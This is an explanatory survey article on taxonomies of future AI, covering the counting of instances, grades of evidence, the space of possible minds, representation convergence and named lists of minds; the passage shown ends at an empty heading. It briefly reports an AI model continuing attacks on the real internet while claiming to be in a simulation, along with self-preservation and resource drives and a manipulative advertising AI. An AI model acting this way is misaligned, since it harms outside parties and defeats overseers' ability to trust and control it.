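# Taxonomies of possible future artificial intelligence and the evidence behind them

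## What these taxonomies claim and what counts as evidence

A taxonomy of future artificial intelligence sorts the forms that AI might take by properties such as speed, number of members or how the parts connect. Philosophers, computer scientists and futurists have proposed such taxonomies since the 1980s. Their types include single minds much faster than a human's, groups of cooperating programs, networks with no centre, and a "global brain" of people and machines. Some of these types now have working examples. Others have not been built, which raises the question of what could count as evidence for them.

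### One AI or a million?

Suppose a company trains one language model and then runs a million copies of it. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's parameters, which the company can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running copy is called an instance. Some instances answer questions from the public. Others work as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Does the company have one AI, a million AIs, or a part of something larger?

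Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that the computing clusters of about 2027 would be able to run millions of instances of an AI model, each at superhuman speed (Fortune, 2026). His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase could describe one AI or many, since a country is one thing with many citizens. The definition behind it, quoted in the e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, is also ambiguous, because each copy can work on an unrelated task or all of them can work together as human colleagues would.

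The number of AIs a company has depends on the unit counted. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews four candidate units that the philosopher David Chalmers has compared. If we count models, the company has one AI, because every copy has the same parameters. Physical instances, meaning the model as it runs on particular hardware, give no clear number because no single piece of hardware matches one conversation. If we count virtual instances (the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware), there are as many AIs as conversations. This has the odd result that one conversation holds two AIs if the system switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through. Chalmers therefore proposes counting threads, which are chains of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

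For some purposes, none of these units works. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a story set in 2030 in which an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consults other companies' models on the way, and leaves the household connected to a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the culprit is one agent or one of 18. They argue that a court can deter such behaviour only by penalising something with a stable and coherent set of goals, and that goals may not follow the boundaries of a model, an instance or a thread. A cluster of copies may share one goal, or its members may compete. They propose that AIs act through registered companies with human owners, and that we count the companies.

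*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model's "self" is its parameters or its goal, that self can exist in many places at once, and ending one instance does not necessarily end it. Whether a million copies would also think as one mind depends instead on how they work together.

Two further terms describe how capable a system is. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far more capable than humans across nearly all of them, though authors differ on whether to compare it with one person or with a large organisation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare it with a large organisation in *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind. Their superintelligence must at least outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single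 problem using 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. A program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify. They allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and they chose this demanding standard partly to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins.

### Distinct, possible, likely

A taxonomy that lists a type of AI may be claiming that the type is distinct from the others, that it is possible under the limits of physics and computation, or that someone is likely to build it.

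AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, shows that a precise definition of a type of AI is no reason to expect that anyone will build it. AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest average performance over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. Few types of mind are defined so precisely. But Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is incomputable, which means that no computer, however large or fast, can carry out the procedure. Real systems can approach its performance but not reach it, so the chance that anyone will build AIXI itself is zero.

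The step from claiming that something is possible to claiming that it is likely is easier to miss. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would develop "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split this thesis into two claims. They accept the first, that an AI *could* end up with such drives, since every step on the way makes the chess computer better at chess. The second, that AIs very likely *would* have them, needs more premises, and humans are a counterexample, since many people make no effort to become more rational or turn down powerful careers. For the second claim to hold, either AIs must have different motives from these people,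 or the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Both are plausible, but Omohundro offered no real evidence for either.

### Five grades of evidence

The support for a type can come in five grades, ordered here by how directly they bear on a real machine.

The first kind of evidence is observation of a working system. The developer of the language model Kimi K2.5 states that it can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, and Arbel and colleagues cite the model as a sign that such swarms are becoming common. A working swarm shows that swarms of that size are possible. Finding out whether the swarm can do anything that its best member could not do alone requires comparing the two.

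The next kind of evidence is analogy with natural cases that someone has measured. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. The strength of such an argument depends on whether the machines share the features that make natural colonies work. One large difference is that digital systems, unlike bees, can copy their memories into one another. Genewein and colleagues add that identical instances can also pool the raw signals from which they learn. These abilities might make AI colonies far stronger than natural ones, or they might make the comparison irrelevant, and we cannot learn which by studying bees.

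Extrapolation extends a measured trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: about 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, and ten years at that rate give a factor of 10 billion. For each AI instance that runs today, there would be enough hardware to run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people. If a sceptic leaves out the growth in spending, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work still falls about fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. The company in the example could then run its million copies for the present price of one. Recent measurements show growth of this general kind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity itself grew by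 a factor of 2.6.

All of this concerns how many copies could run and offers little evidence about what they could achieve together. Any trend can also break, so Armstrong and colleagues propose testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, does well on this test because it survived several changes of technology. The economist Robin Hanson's model does badly. It predicts the next great economic revolution from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry, and a different climate or a Europe without much coal could have changed those dates considerably.

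The fourth grade is theory or proof, whose reach is easy to overestimate. Building on the "no free lunch" theorems, Bruce Edmonds proved that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues find that this places almost no practical limit on superintelligence, because a program could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet. A theorem usually supports a type less strongly than observation does, since it holds for an idealised agent and real machines are messier, but a sound impossibility proof is the strongest evidence against a type.

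Conceivability is the weakest grade. It means that someone has described the type in a thought experiment or a story without obvious contradiction. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes conversations with Molly, a woman of the future who recounts the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues say plainly that a story is neither a prediction nor evidence for a particular future, but they find testable claims in how its characters react, such as the claim that people will perceive feelings in machines.

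Fiction can also bias the list of types itself. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods for thinking about the subject, describes a "pressure to embody". Robots and androids are easier to film and write about than algorithms, computer networks or swarms, so audiences meet them far more often. A taxonomy drawn from novels and cinema would include too many robots and too few of the distributed, decentralised systems that much of the research literature discusses.

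### How people have predicted AI

The five grades leave out expert opinion, which is probably the most common support for claims about future AI. The reason comes from the work of Armstrong and colleagues, who sorted AI predictions once by kind and once by method.

They distinguish four kinds of claim. Timelines and outcomes are predictions of when something will happen, such as Alan Turing's estimate of how machines would do on the Turing test by the year 2000. Scenarios are conditional, for example that if an AI as able as a human arrives and is cheap to copy and run, mass unemployment will follow. Plans are claims that a certain project would succeed, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth kind, "issues and metastatements", covers problems for approaches to AI, impossibility results, and claims about AI in general, such as Omohundro's drives. The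 claim that a type of AI is possible is therefore a metastatement, and a claim about what would follow from building it is a scenario.

There are six methods of prediction. A causal model predicts a result from known causes. A non-causal model extends a trend without an account of what drives it, and Moore's law is the standard example. In the "outside view", a forecaster groups several cases together and expects the new one to behave like the rest. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions mix several of these methods, and expert judgement tends to fill gaps in the argument.

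Expert judgement turned out to be of very little use for predicting when AI would arrive. From a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, Armstrong and colleagues took the 95 that gave a timeline for AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the predictions placed AI between 15 and 25 years ahead of the time of writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. The psychology of expertise explains why, since experts do well on repetitive problems that they can break into parts and that give them quick feedback on their mistakes. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites a similar finding by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, that expert intuition is valid only where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice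 with feedback. Forecasters in 2014 had almost no feedback because the kind of AI they were predicting did not exist.

Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) reply in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that although single breakthroughs may be unpredictable, long-run progress in computer hardware and several other fields has been strikingly regular. They add that the average of many forecasts is more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's. Both points are fair, but they support using measured trends and pooled estimates, and give no reason to put special weight on one eminent person's opinion that a certain type of AI is coming.

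Armstrong and colleagues find more value in philosophical argument than one might expect. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no standing in computer science, correctly predicted that programs would struggle with ambiguity and context in human language. He then went too far by suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. Even John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing, yields predictions if one examines the intuitions behind it. One is that researchers will not succeed by labelling a program's symbols "red" or "block" and treating the labels as understanding. Philosophers' arguments worked as warnings and as lists of unsolved problems, but much less well as confident statements of what must happen.

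The sample is small, and the way its cases were chosen is flawed. A reader of Armstrong's post about the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that Dreyfus was included because he had been partly right, which makes outsiders look more accurate than they are. This is a good objection to the case studies, but it does not apply to the 95 timelines, which came from a search of the online literature.

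### Evidence about machines nobody has built

Armstrong and colleagues use perpetual motion machines to show that an impossibility result is a prediction like any other. The evidence against such machines is overwhelming, even though nobody has built one, because the law of conservation of energy covers them all. There can be the same sort of evidence against a type of AI with no instances, if it would have to compute something incomputable or send signals faster than light.

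Evidence for a type of future AI usually supports some of its properties rather than the whole type. Existing systems may have several of the properties even when none has them all. One proposed type is a superintelligence made of a million copies of one model. Digital computers routinely make perfect copies of programs and their memory, swarms of a hundred agents exist, and the growth in computing power is well documented. It is less certain that ability keeps rising as copies are added, and informed people disagree about it. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, takes the sceptical side, and Giansiracusa took the other side a week later. Researchers can test this property on groups much smaller than a million.

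Failed objections to a thesis are also weak evidence for it. Critics have often proposed easy ways to refute the thesis that AIs would be dangerous unless exceptionally well programmed, and Armstrong and colleagues note that its defenders found a flaw each time. Armstrong and colleagues say this is a reason to distrust the next easy objection, but not a proof.

Genewein and colleagues approach superintelligence in general in two ways. They extrapolate from present systems and trends, though superintelligence may turn out to be quite unlike them. They also use AIXI, which nobody can build, as an upper limit, because no system can get more out of its experience than AIXI would, averaged over all computable tasks.

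## The space of possible minds

The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, natural or artificial, pictured as points that differ along many dimensions. A taxonomy of future AI divides up one region of this space. Later taxonomies took this central image from *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes human and animal minds, extraterrestrial intelligence, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI we might build.

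The image also implies that a future AI's mind will probably be far from ours, and alien to us, because humans occupy only a tiny part of an enormous space. Writers who have tried to show that the space is enormous have mostly succeeded, but its size alone doesn't show where in it a future AI will probably be.

### What Sloman proposed

Sloman proposed studying "behaving systems", a term that avoids deciding in advance which of them have minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, describes two levels of work in the proposal. Researchers would survey what different systems can do, and then explain the results by the systems' designs. For example, an ant and a delivery robot might both find their way home, so the survey would record the same ability for both. But the ant may keep track of its own steps and turns while the robot consults a stored map, and researchers could use this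 difference to predict what will happen if someone picks each one up and puts it down elsewhere.

Sloman suggested using the idea of a virtual machine for the explanations. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as running software, such as a spreadsheet. We can describe a spreadsheet's cells and formulas, and explain its results, without knowing which chip it runs on. If minds are like this, a brain and a computer could have minds of the same design.

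Sloman also argued that the space contains many discontinuities. A system's memory can grow a little at a time, but a system either can or cannot rewrite its own instructions, and extra memory alone will not give it that ability. He also argued that the space does not divide neatly into minds and everything else, and he hoped researchers would stop trying to draw that line and compare systems property by property.

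Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties by which Sloman divides the space of possible minds. One is whether a system is connected to an external environment, as a thermostat is but a program that searches for prime numbers is not. Another is whether its plan is static, like a washing machine's fixed cycle, or dynamic, like the route a satellite navigation system recalculates when the driver misses a turn. Some systems can model others, as a poker player does when guessing what an opponent believes. Some have meta-motives, which are motives about motives, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

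Fourteen of the fifteen divisions in Sloman's scheme are two-way. If they were independent, they would define 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, kinds of system. The true number, though still large, must be smaller because some combinations make no sense. For example, a system without goals cannot postpone one.

A design is also good or bad only for a particular purpose. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman asks researchers to study both the space of designs and the sets of requirements that different minds meet, which he calls niches.

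### Maps of the space

The best-known picture of the space comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In the 2008 version that Yampolskiy quotes, a tiny circle in one corner of a huge map contains all humans. A larger circle, still tiny, contains all biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The whole map lies within a larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection is in that larger space but outside the map, because it creates complex machinery without a mind.

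Humans sit close together on this map because they share one brain architecture, whereas "AI" covers almost any other mind that someone could build. Yudkowsky used this to warn against generalising about all possible minds. There are up to two to the power of a trillion minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, so the claim that all of them do X has up to that many chances to be false, and the claim that at least one does X has as many chances to be true. This is a good reason not to assume that every sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, or must want power. It does not show how likely any of these minds is to exist, and the sizes of the circles are not based on measurements.

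*On the Way to Intelligence Singularity* (Havel, 2013) describes a space with one axis for every conceivable ability, including abilities nobody has discovered yet. An axis has a numerical scale if the ability can be measured, an order from weaker to stronger if it can only be ranked, and the values yes and no if it is either present or absent. Each person, machine or network is a single point in this space.

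The abilities have no common unit, so a point's distance from the origin has no meaning and the space provides no overall ranking. Havel instead compares profiles, the relative weights of the different abilities, which correspond to directions from the origin. A chess program and an interpreter lie in different directions, so neither is more intelligent than the other. A stronger chess program lies further out in the same direction as a weaker one, so those two can be ranked. A system can also change direction, for example through retraining, or acquire a skill it lacked entirely, which moves it into a new dimension.

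In his chapter in Kelemen, Romportl and Zackova's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Havel warns about comparisons between "man" and "machine". People say that man can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, though hardly anyone can. This "man" combines the best abilities of the whole group, some of which might be incompatible in one person. Havel also insists that the space of possible minds is a metaphor and "by no means a mathematical model". Other researchers have mapped actual organisms and machines by placing known systems on a few chosen axes.

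### Counting minds

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that possible minds are countable, meaning they could be put in a list with a first, a second, a third and so on. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an instantiated intelligence with knowledge about its environment, and assumes materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. If we accept materialism, Yampolskiy argues, we must also accept that accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. These simulations belong to the same class as AI programs, so all minds are programs that show intelligence when they run in a real or virtual body. Every program is a string of zeros and ones that stands for a whole number (101010 is 42 in binary), so each mind has its own number.

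The argument is weakest where it moves from materialism to the claim that minds are software. A computer may not be able to simulate every physical process exactly, and a simulated mind might not be a mind, just as a simulated storm is not wet. Computationalism is the further thesis that a simulated mind would be a mind, and Yampolskiy acknowledges later in the paper that simulated copies of people depend on it. Anyone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument will reject this step. The objection matters little for a taxonomy of future AI, since AI systems are programs whatever brains may be.

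Yampolskiy then proves that there are infinitely many possible minds, assuming that knowledge of a single unique fact is enough to distinguish one mind from another. If a mind M has the favourite number N, a copy of M with only the favourite number changed to N+1 differs from M by one fact, so it is a new mind. Changing the number to N+2 in a copy of that mind produces a third, and this process can be repeated forever.

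The proof is valid, but it shows only that a mind can have endless variants, not that there are endless kinds of mind. Every mind in the series is M with a single fact changed. Yampolskiy's two alternative proofs have the same weakness. One adds a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on, which gives a series of minds that reach the same answers ever more slowly. The other keeps adding sensors or manipulators. Sloman's discontinuities would determine how many kinds there are, but none of the proofs address them. The assumption that a single fact is enough to distinguish two minds is also very strict. Yampolskiy notes that, taken to the extreme, it means anyone who learns something becomes a different mind.

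Even this infinity disappears on real hardware. A machine with *b* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> states, so there is a largest favourite number it can store. Yampolskiy allows for such a limit, remarking that the largest mind may be the design at the physical limits of computation.

No test can sort all programs into minds and non-minds if being a mind is a property of behaviour, as it is on Yampolskiy's definition. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So even if minds are numbers, we can't list them by checking each whole number in turn and keeping those that encode a mind. People can still recognise particular minds when they meet them.

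Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the theorem by stopping each check after a fixed time. But a check that works by running the program will then miss any mind too slow to be identified before the cut-off, and the series of delayed minds contains infinitely many of those. Minds are still countable, because proving this requires no test for minds, but we cannot write out the list. This gives some mathematical support to Sloman's advice against starting from a line between minds and non-minds.

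### From a vast space to alien machines

Yampolskiy expects that studying this space will reveal the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of humanity. *Artificial Fun* (2016) concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, on the grounds that the space is vast and a human mind can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. This does not follow, because a nonhuman mind may be far less intelligent than any human, or may have a mix of abilities that we cannot rank against ours.

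The word "most" is hard to define for an infinite set of possible minds. In an infinite list, the share of members with some property can depend on the order of the list. Half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Nor can we give every mind the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. They would add up to zero if each were zero, and to infinity if each were positive. Someone has to choose weights, for instance by favouring shorter programs, and that choice can decide whether alien minds are in the majority.

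Even if we agree on the weights, we cannot infer which AIs will come about from a count of possibilities, because nobody picks AI systems at random. Printed pages almost always make sense, even though almost every possible page of 2,000 characters is gibberish, because people write pages to say something. A commenter on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *The Design Space of Minds in General* asked instead about the AIs that a near-term human civilisation could practically discover or invent. These are a small part of all possible AIs, chosen by the people who make them.

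The chance that future AI will be alien depends on how people make it. The space of possible minds is so large that we can't assume an intelligent machine must resemble us. Nor can we assume it would share our goals, if Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Both are claims about what is possible, so they don't establish how likely an alien AI is. People choose what to build, but this doesn't guarantee a humanlike result, because a developer who selects programs for good performance may get ones that achieve it by means nobody had in mind.

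*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates several senses in which a machine may be "alien". It may have abilities unlike ours. It may have goals that conflict with ours but that we can describe well, or it may produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they hear them. In the strongest sense, it uses concepts for which humans have no adequate counterpart. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls advanced AI an "alien mind", he is referring mainly to its origin and its uneven abilities.

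### Do present models converge?

Developers train language models mostly on text that people wrote, then adjust them with human instructions, preferences and evaluations. Pierucci and colleagues are looking for alien concepts, but they grant that this training should give models many human concepts, and researchers have found many of these. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, researchers identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to refusing requests. Removing this direction substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them.

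According to the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, training on text teaches a language model to simulate a range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. On this view, we can describe the Assistant's traits in roughly human psychological terms. The rival "Shoggoth" view, at its most extreme, is that the underlying model has its own agency and only playacts the Assistant. Either view could be true of a model trained on human data.

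Models trained in different ways may end up alike. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even when one network handles images and the other text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, capable systems will cluster in one region of Yudkowsky's map, which makes the map a poor guide to real systems.

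One way to test the idea is to give two networks the same 1,001 items and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the share of neighbours the two networks have in common. Two unrelated networks would score 1% on average by chance, because each item's ten neighbours are chosen from 1,000 other items.

Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the items, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these overstate the similarity between large models. The score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the length of the lists of numbers and *n* is the number of items. Larger networks tend to use longer lists, so they look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to get inflated scores, because researchers commonly compare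 every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers give 576 pairs and two networks of 48 layers give 2,304, and the highest score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows.

To correct both errors, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network to break the pairing and recomputed the score many times. They counted a real score as zero unless it beat nearly all of the shuffled ones. When the score was the best match over many layers, they ran the same search on the shuffled data. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still matched on which items were neighbours, even between images and text, but not on how far away those neighbours were. They named the surviving claim, that networks converge on which things are near which, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after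 Plato's student.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the two sets of measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction for choosing the best layer can by itself remove the trend, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

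*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a common measure of overall similarity, trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. These figures suggest that training makes models less similar, and that some of what they share comes from their common architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, so chance may account for part of the higher score. The convergence was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. It was also concentrated in how models process their input, so two models may take in a question in much the same way and then work on it quite differently.

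*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that different representations place the same items near each other, and the dispute is only over how much more they have in common.

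Models could all converge on an organisation that no human shares, so convergence among them would not make them humanlike. Comparisons with brains test for human likeness more directly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle several kinds of data should each match brain recordings better. Pierucci and colleagues mention a network that learned to place odorous molecules on a map. The same map predicted the responses of receptors and neurons, as well as behaviour, in distantly related animal species.

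Representations can be very similar and still differ in meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, partly because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, an internal state that becomes active for horses, and also for cows on a dark night, could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or dark cow" and always be right. Similarity scores cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

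### Concepts without human names

In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues argued for alienness in its strongest sense. They use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. Their formal argument resembles Yampolskiy's. They treat a property of a model's internal state as a set of possible states, so *N* states give 2<sup>*N*</sup> properties. Three hundred states give more properties than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real models have vastly more states. Human descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of these properties.

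This applies the argument from vastness to a single machine, and it has the same gap, because almost all of those sets are arbitrary collections that play no part in the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the existence of xeno-representations in trained models as an empirical question. They propose searching for internal structures that recur across contexts, change a model's behaviour when researchers alter them, and do not fit any stable human label. They do not present a confirmed case, only hypothetical examples such as an "echoid" that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling.

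However, they weaken the evidence on the other side. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, but they mostly use methods that start from familiar concepts. For example, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity with labels such as "true" and "false", so it can find only the concepts that were labeled. Such findings show that human concepts are present, but not what share of a model's concepts are human.

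A model's own explanations can be unreliable evidence of how it thinks. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was working in a simulation, despite growing evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic afterwards cautioned against inferring what the model "believed" from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues rightly do not count this as a xeno-representation, since an explanation can be unreliable without any alien concept behind it.

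Researchers have measured cases of non-human organisation, but these are more modest. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles and use those circles in calculations. Days and months are human concepts, though the models developed the circular arrangement themselves. Communication between agents has drifted further from human forms. In experiments by Kottur and colleagues, agents developed codes that brought almost perfect success at their task but that people could hardly interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela began with agents that had learned to communicate in human language, then rewarded them for success at a task. The messages remained useful to the agents but moved away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to limit the drift.

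These last two experiments are the most direct evidence on whether future AI will be alien, because they vary how people make the system. Training on human text makes a model's concepts more like human ones, while rewarding only results can let them diverge. The balance between the two in future training is a better guide to how alien AI will be than the size of the space of possible minds.

### Where consciousness lies

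Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds, and doubts that a high level of intelligence requires it. The aspects of consciousness occur together in humans but might occur separately in a machine, which could be aware of its surroundings yet feel no emotion and be incapable of suffering. Shanahan also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language to question most people's intuition that there must be a fact about whether any given system is conscious, whatever we decide to call it. If there need not be such a fact, consciousness cannot serve as a yes-or-no axis in a space like Havel's. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and their most common answer was 100%. These estimates do not indicate which systems would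 be conscious.

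## Lists of kinds of minds and how they are built

Sloman wanted researchers to compare minds property by property. Several later writers instead named whole kinds of mind, such as the "hive mind" and the "hyperhuman AI".

To work as a taxonomy, a list of kinds of minds should divide them by a single principle, and every mind should fit exactly one type. A library with one shelf for novels, one for French books and one for large books would not meet this standard. It divides books by genre, language and size, a large French novel belongs on all three shelves, and a small English cookbook belongs on none.

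### From an open list to a scale

The loosest list is Kevin Kelly's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. Its 29 entries include a very fast human mind, an immortal mind, a "cyborg" that is half human and half machine, a very slow "invisible" mind spread over a large distance, and a mind that can clone itself and remain in unity with its clones. The list also distinguishes a "global mind", made of brains that each fall below some critical level, from a "hive mind", whose members are all above it. Kelly presented the entries as jottings in no particular order and warned that they might contradict each other. His one assumption was that a mind that is better at some things will be worse at others.

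Yampolskiy calls Kelly's taxonomy "really just a list", and it fails all three tests. Kelly sorts minds by speed, size, lifespan, purpose and material at once. The entries overlap, since a cyborg could also be immortal. A spider, which presumably has neither general intelligence nor self-awareness, has no obvious entry. The last entry, a vast mind that communicates faster than light, contradicts physics as we know it.

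Kelly tried a single principle the following year. In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, he sorted minds by whether they can produce a mind greater than themselves, which gave five kinds:

1. minds that can imagine a greater mind
2. minds that can imagine one but not design it
3. minds that can design one
4. minds that can create a greater mind which then creates a greater one still
5. minds that cannot design a greater mind but can build a platform on which one emerges, as Kelly believes people are doing with the web

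Sorting minds by a single principle does not prevent overlaps or gaps. Every mind of the second kind also belongs to the first, and an ant belongs to none of the kinds because it presumably cannot imagine a greater mind.

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall classifies AIs by comparing them with people, mainly by ability, and names each kind with a Greek prefix. A *hypohuman* AI is below human ability and, in a second sense of the prefix, under human rule. *Diahuman* describes the phase in which AI is crossing the range of human ability, already above it in some skills and still below it in others. An *epihuman* AI is just above the range of individual humans. Hall models it as ten very smart people without egos, each copied a hundred times, with all thousand copies working on one project. A *hyperhuman* AI is like a thousand epihuman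 AIs tightly integrated, or a million of these people, and Hall expects it to be about as productive as the whole human race.

Hall's other two kinds are parahuman and allohuman AI. Designers build a *parahuman* AI around theories of how people work, so that it can work alongside them, like a tutor that models how each student learns. An *allohuman* AI has senses, motives or ways of communicating unlike ours, and might resemble an intelligent ant. Hall says neither term implies a level of ability, so a machine can be both parahuman and hypohuman. Yampolskiy's survey, however, does imply a level when it describes allohuman AI as "as capable as humans, but in different areas".

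The list therefore mixes two criteria, how able a machine is and how humanlike it is. Separating them would help, but the parahuman and allohuman kinds would still overlap. For example, Hall imagines an advertising AI that knows how to win a customer's trust without deserving it. Such a machine could understand people very well and still have quite alien motives.

### Kinds of body

In *The Hidden Pattern*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2006) sorts minds mainly by their bodies. A body is a system that a mind is particularly attached to and through which it senses and acts. The body can be part of a simulated world.

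- A *singly embodied* mind has one body, as a human does.
- A *multiply embodied* mind has several bodies that are nearly disconnected, meaning that far less information flows between them than within each one. Goertzel's example is a program that controls a dozen robots.
- A *flexibly embodied* mind can switch bodies and is not attached to any of them, like a person who plays different characters in a video game.
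- A *non-embodied* mind has no body, such as one that only proves theorems and communicates only in formulas.

These four kinds follow one principle and cover nearly every case. The *mindplex*, a mind with at least some parts that are themselves minds, does not fit among them. Goertzel notes that it may have one body, several or none. He also divides minds by whether they have huge or modest resources, by how far they can modify themselves, and by whether they run on quantum or classical physics. Yampolskiy's survey puts eight of these terms in a single list, with "quantum" beside "singly embodied", although Goertzel treats the quantum division as independent of the rest.

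Goertzel also deliberately relaxes the second test by letting systems belong to a type by degrees. Human society, for example, is a mind "to an extent" and perhaps a mindplex. Three years earlier, Goertzel's *Mindplexes* had set a stricter standard, which required both the members and the whole to have their own control system and "theater of consciousness", with neither level dominating. A healthy human mind fails this standard because the whole dominates its parts, and a social group fails because its members dominate.

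The futurist Alexey Turchin attempted the broadest list in *The map of the methods of optimisation (types of intelligence)*, which is meant to include every known and possible optimisation process. Turchin defines such a process as an ability to search quickly through possible solutions by some criterion. The list therefore includes processes that Yudkowsky's map places outside the minds, such as natural selection. Turchin marks hypothetical processes in red, a useful distinction that Kelly, Hall and Goertzel don't mark in their lists.

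Such wide coverage makes it hard to distinguish the types. Turchin described the internet as self-aware because people study it and publish their research there. A reader objected that a printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with an article about itself would then be self-aware too. Turchin replied that the encyclopaedia is not an agent, although its authors are, whereas the internet includes agents who think about it. The reader pointed out that people then supply the self-awareness in both cases. If the internet includes its users, it is not a separate type from human intelligence.

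### Building from concepts or from cases

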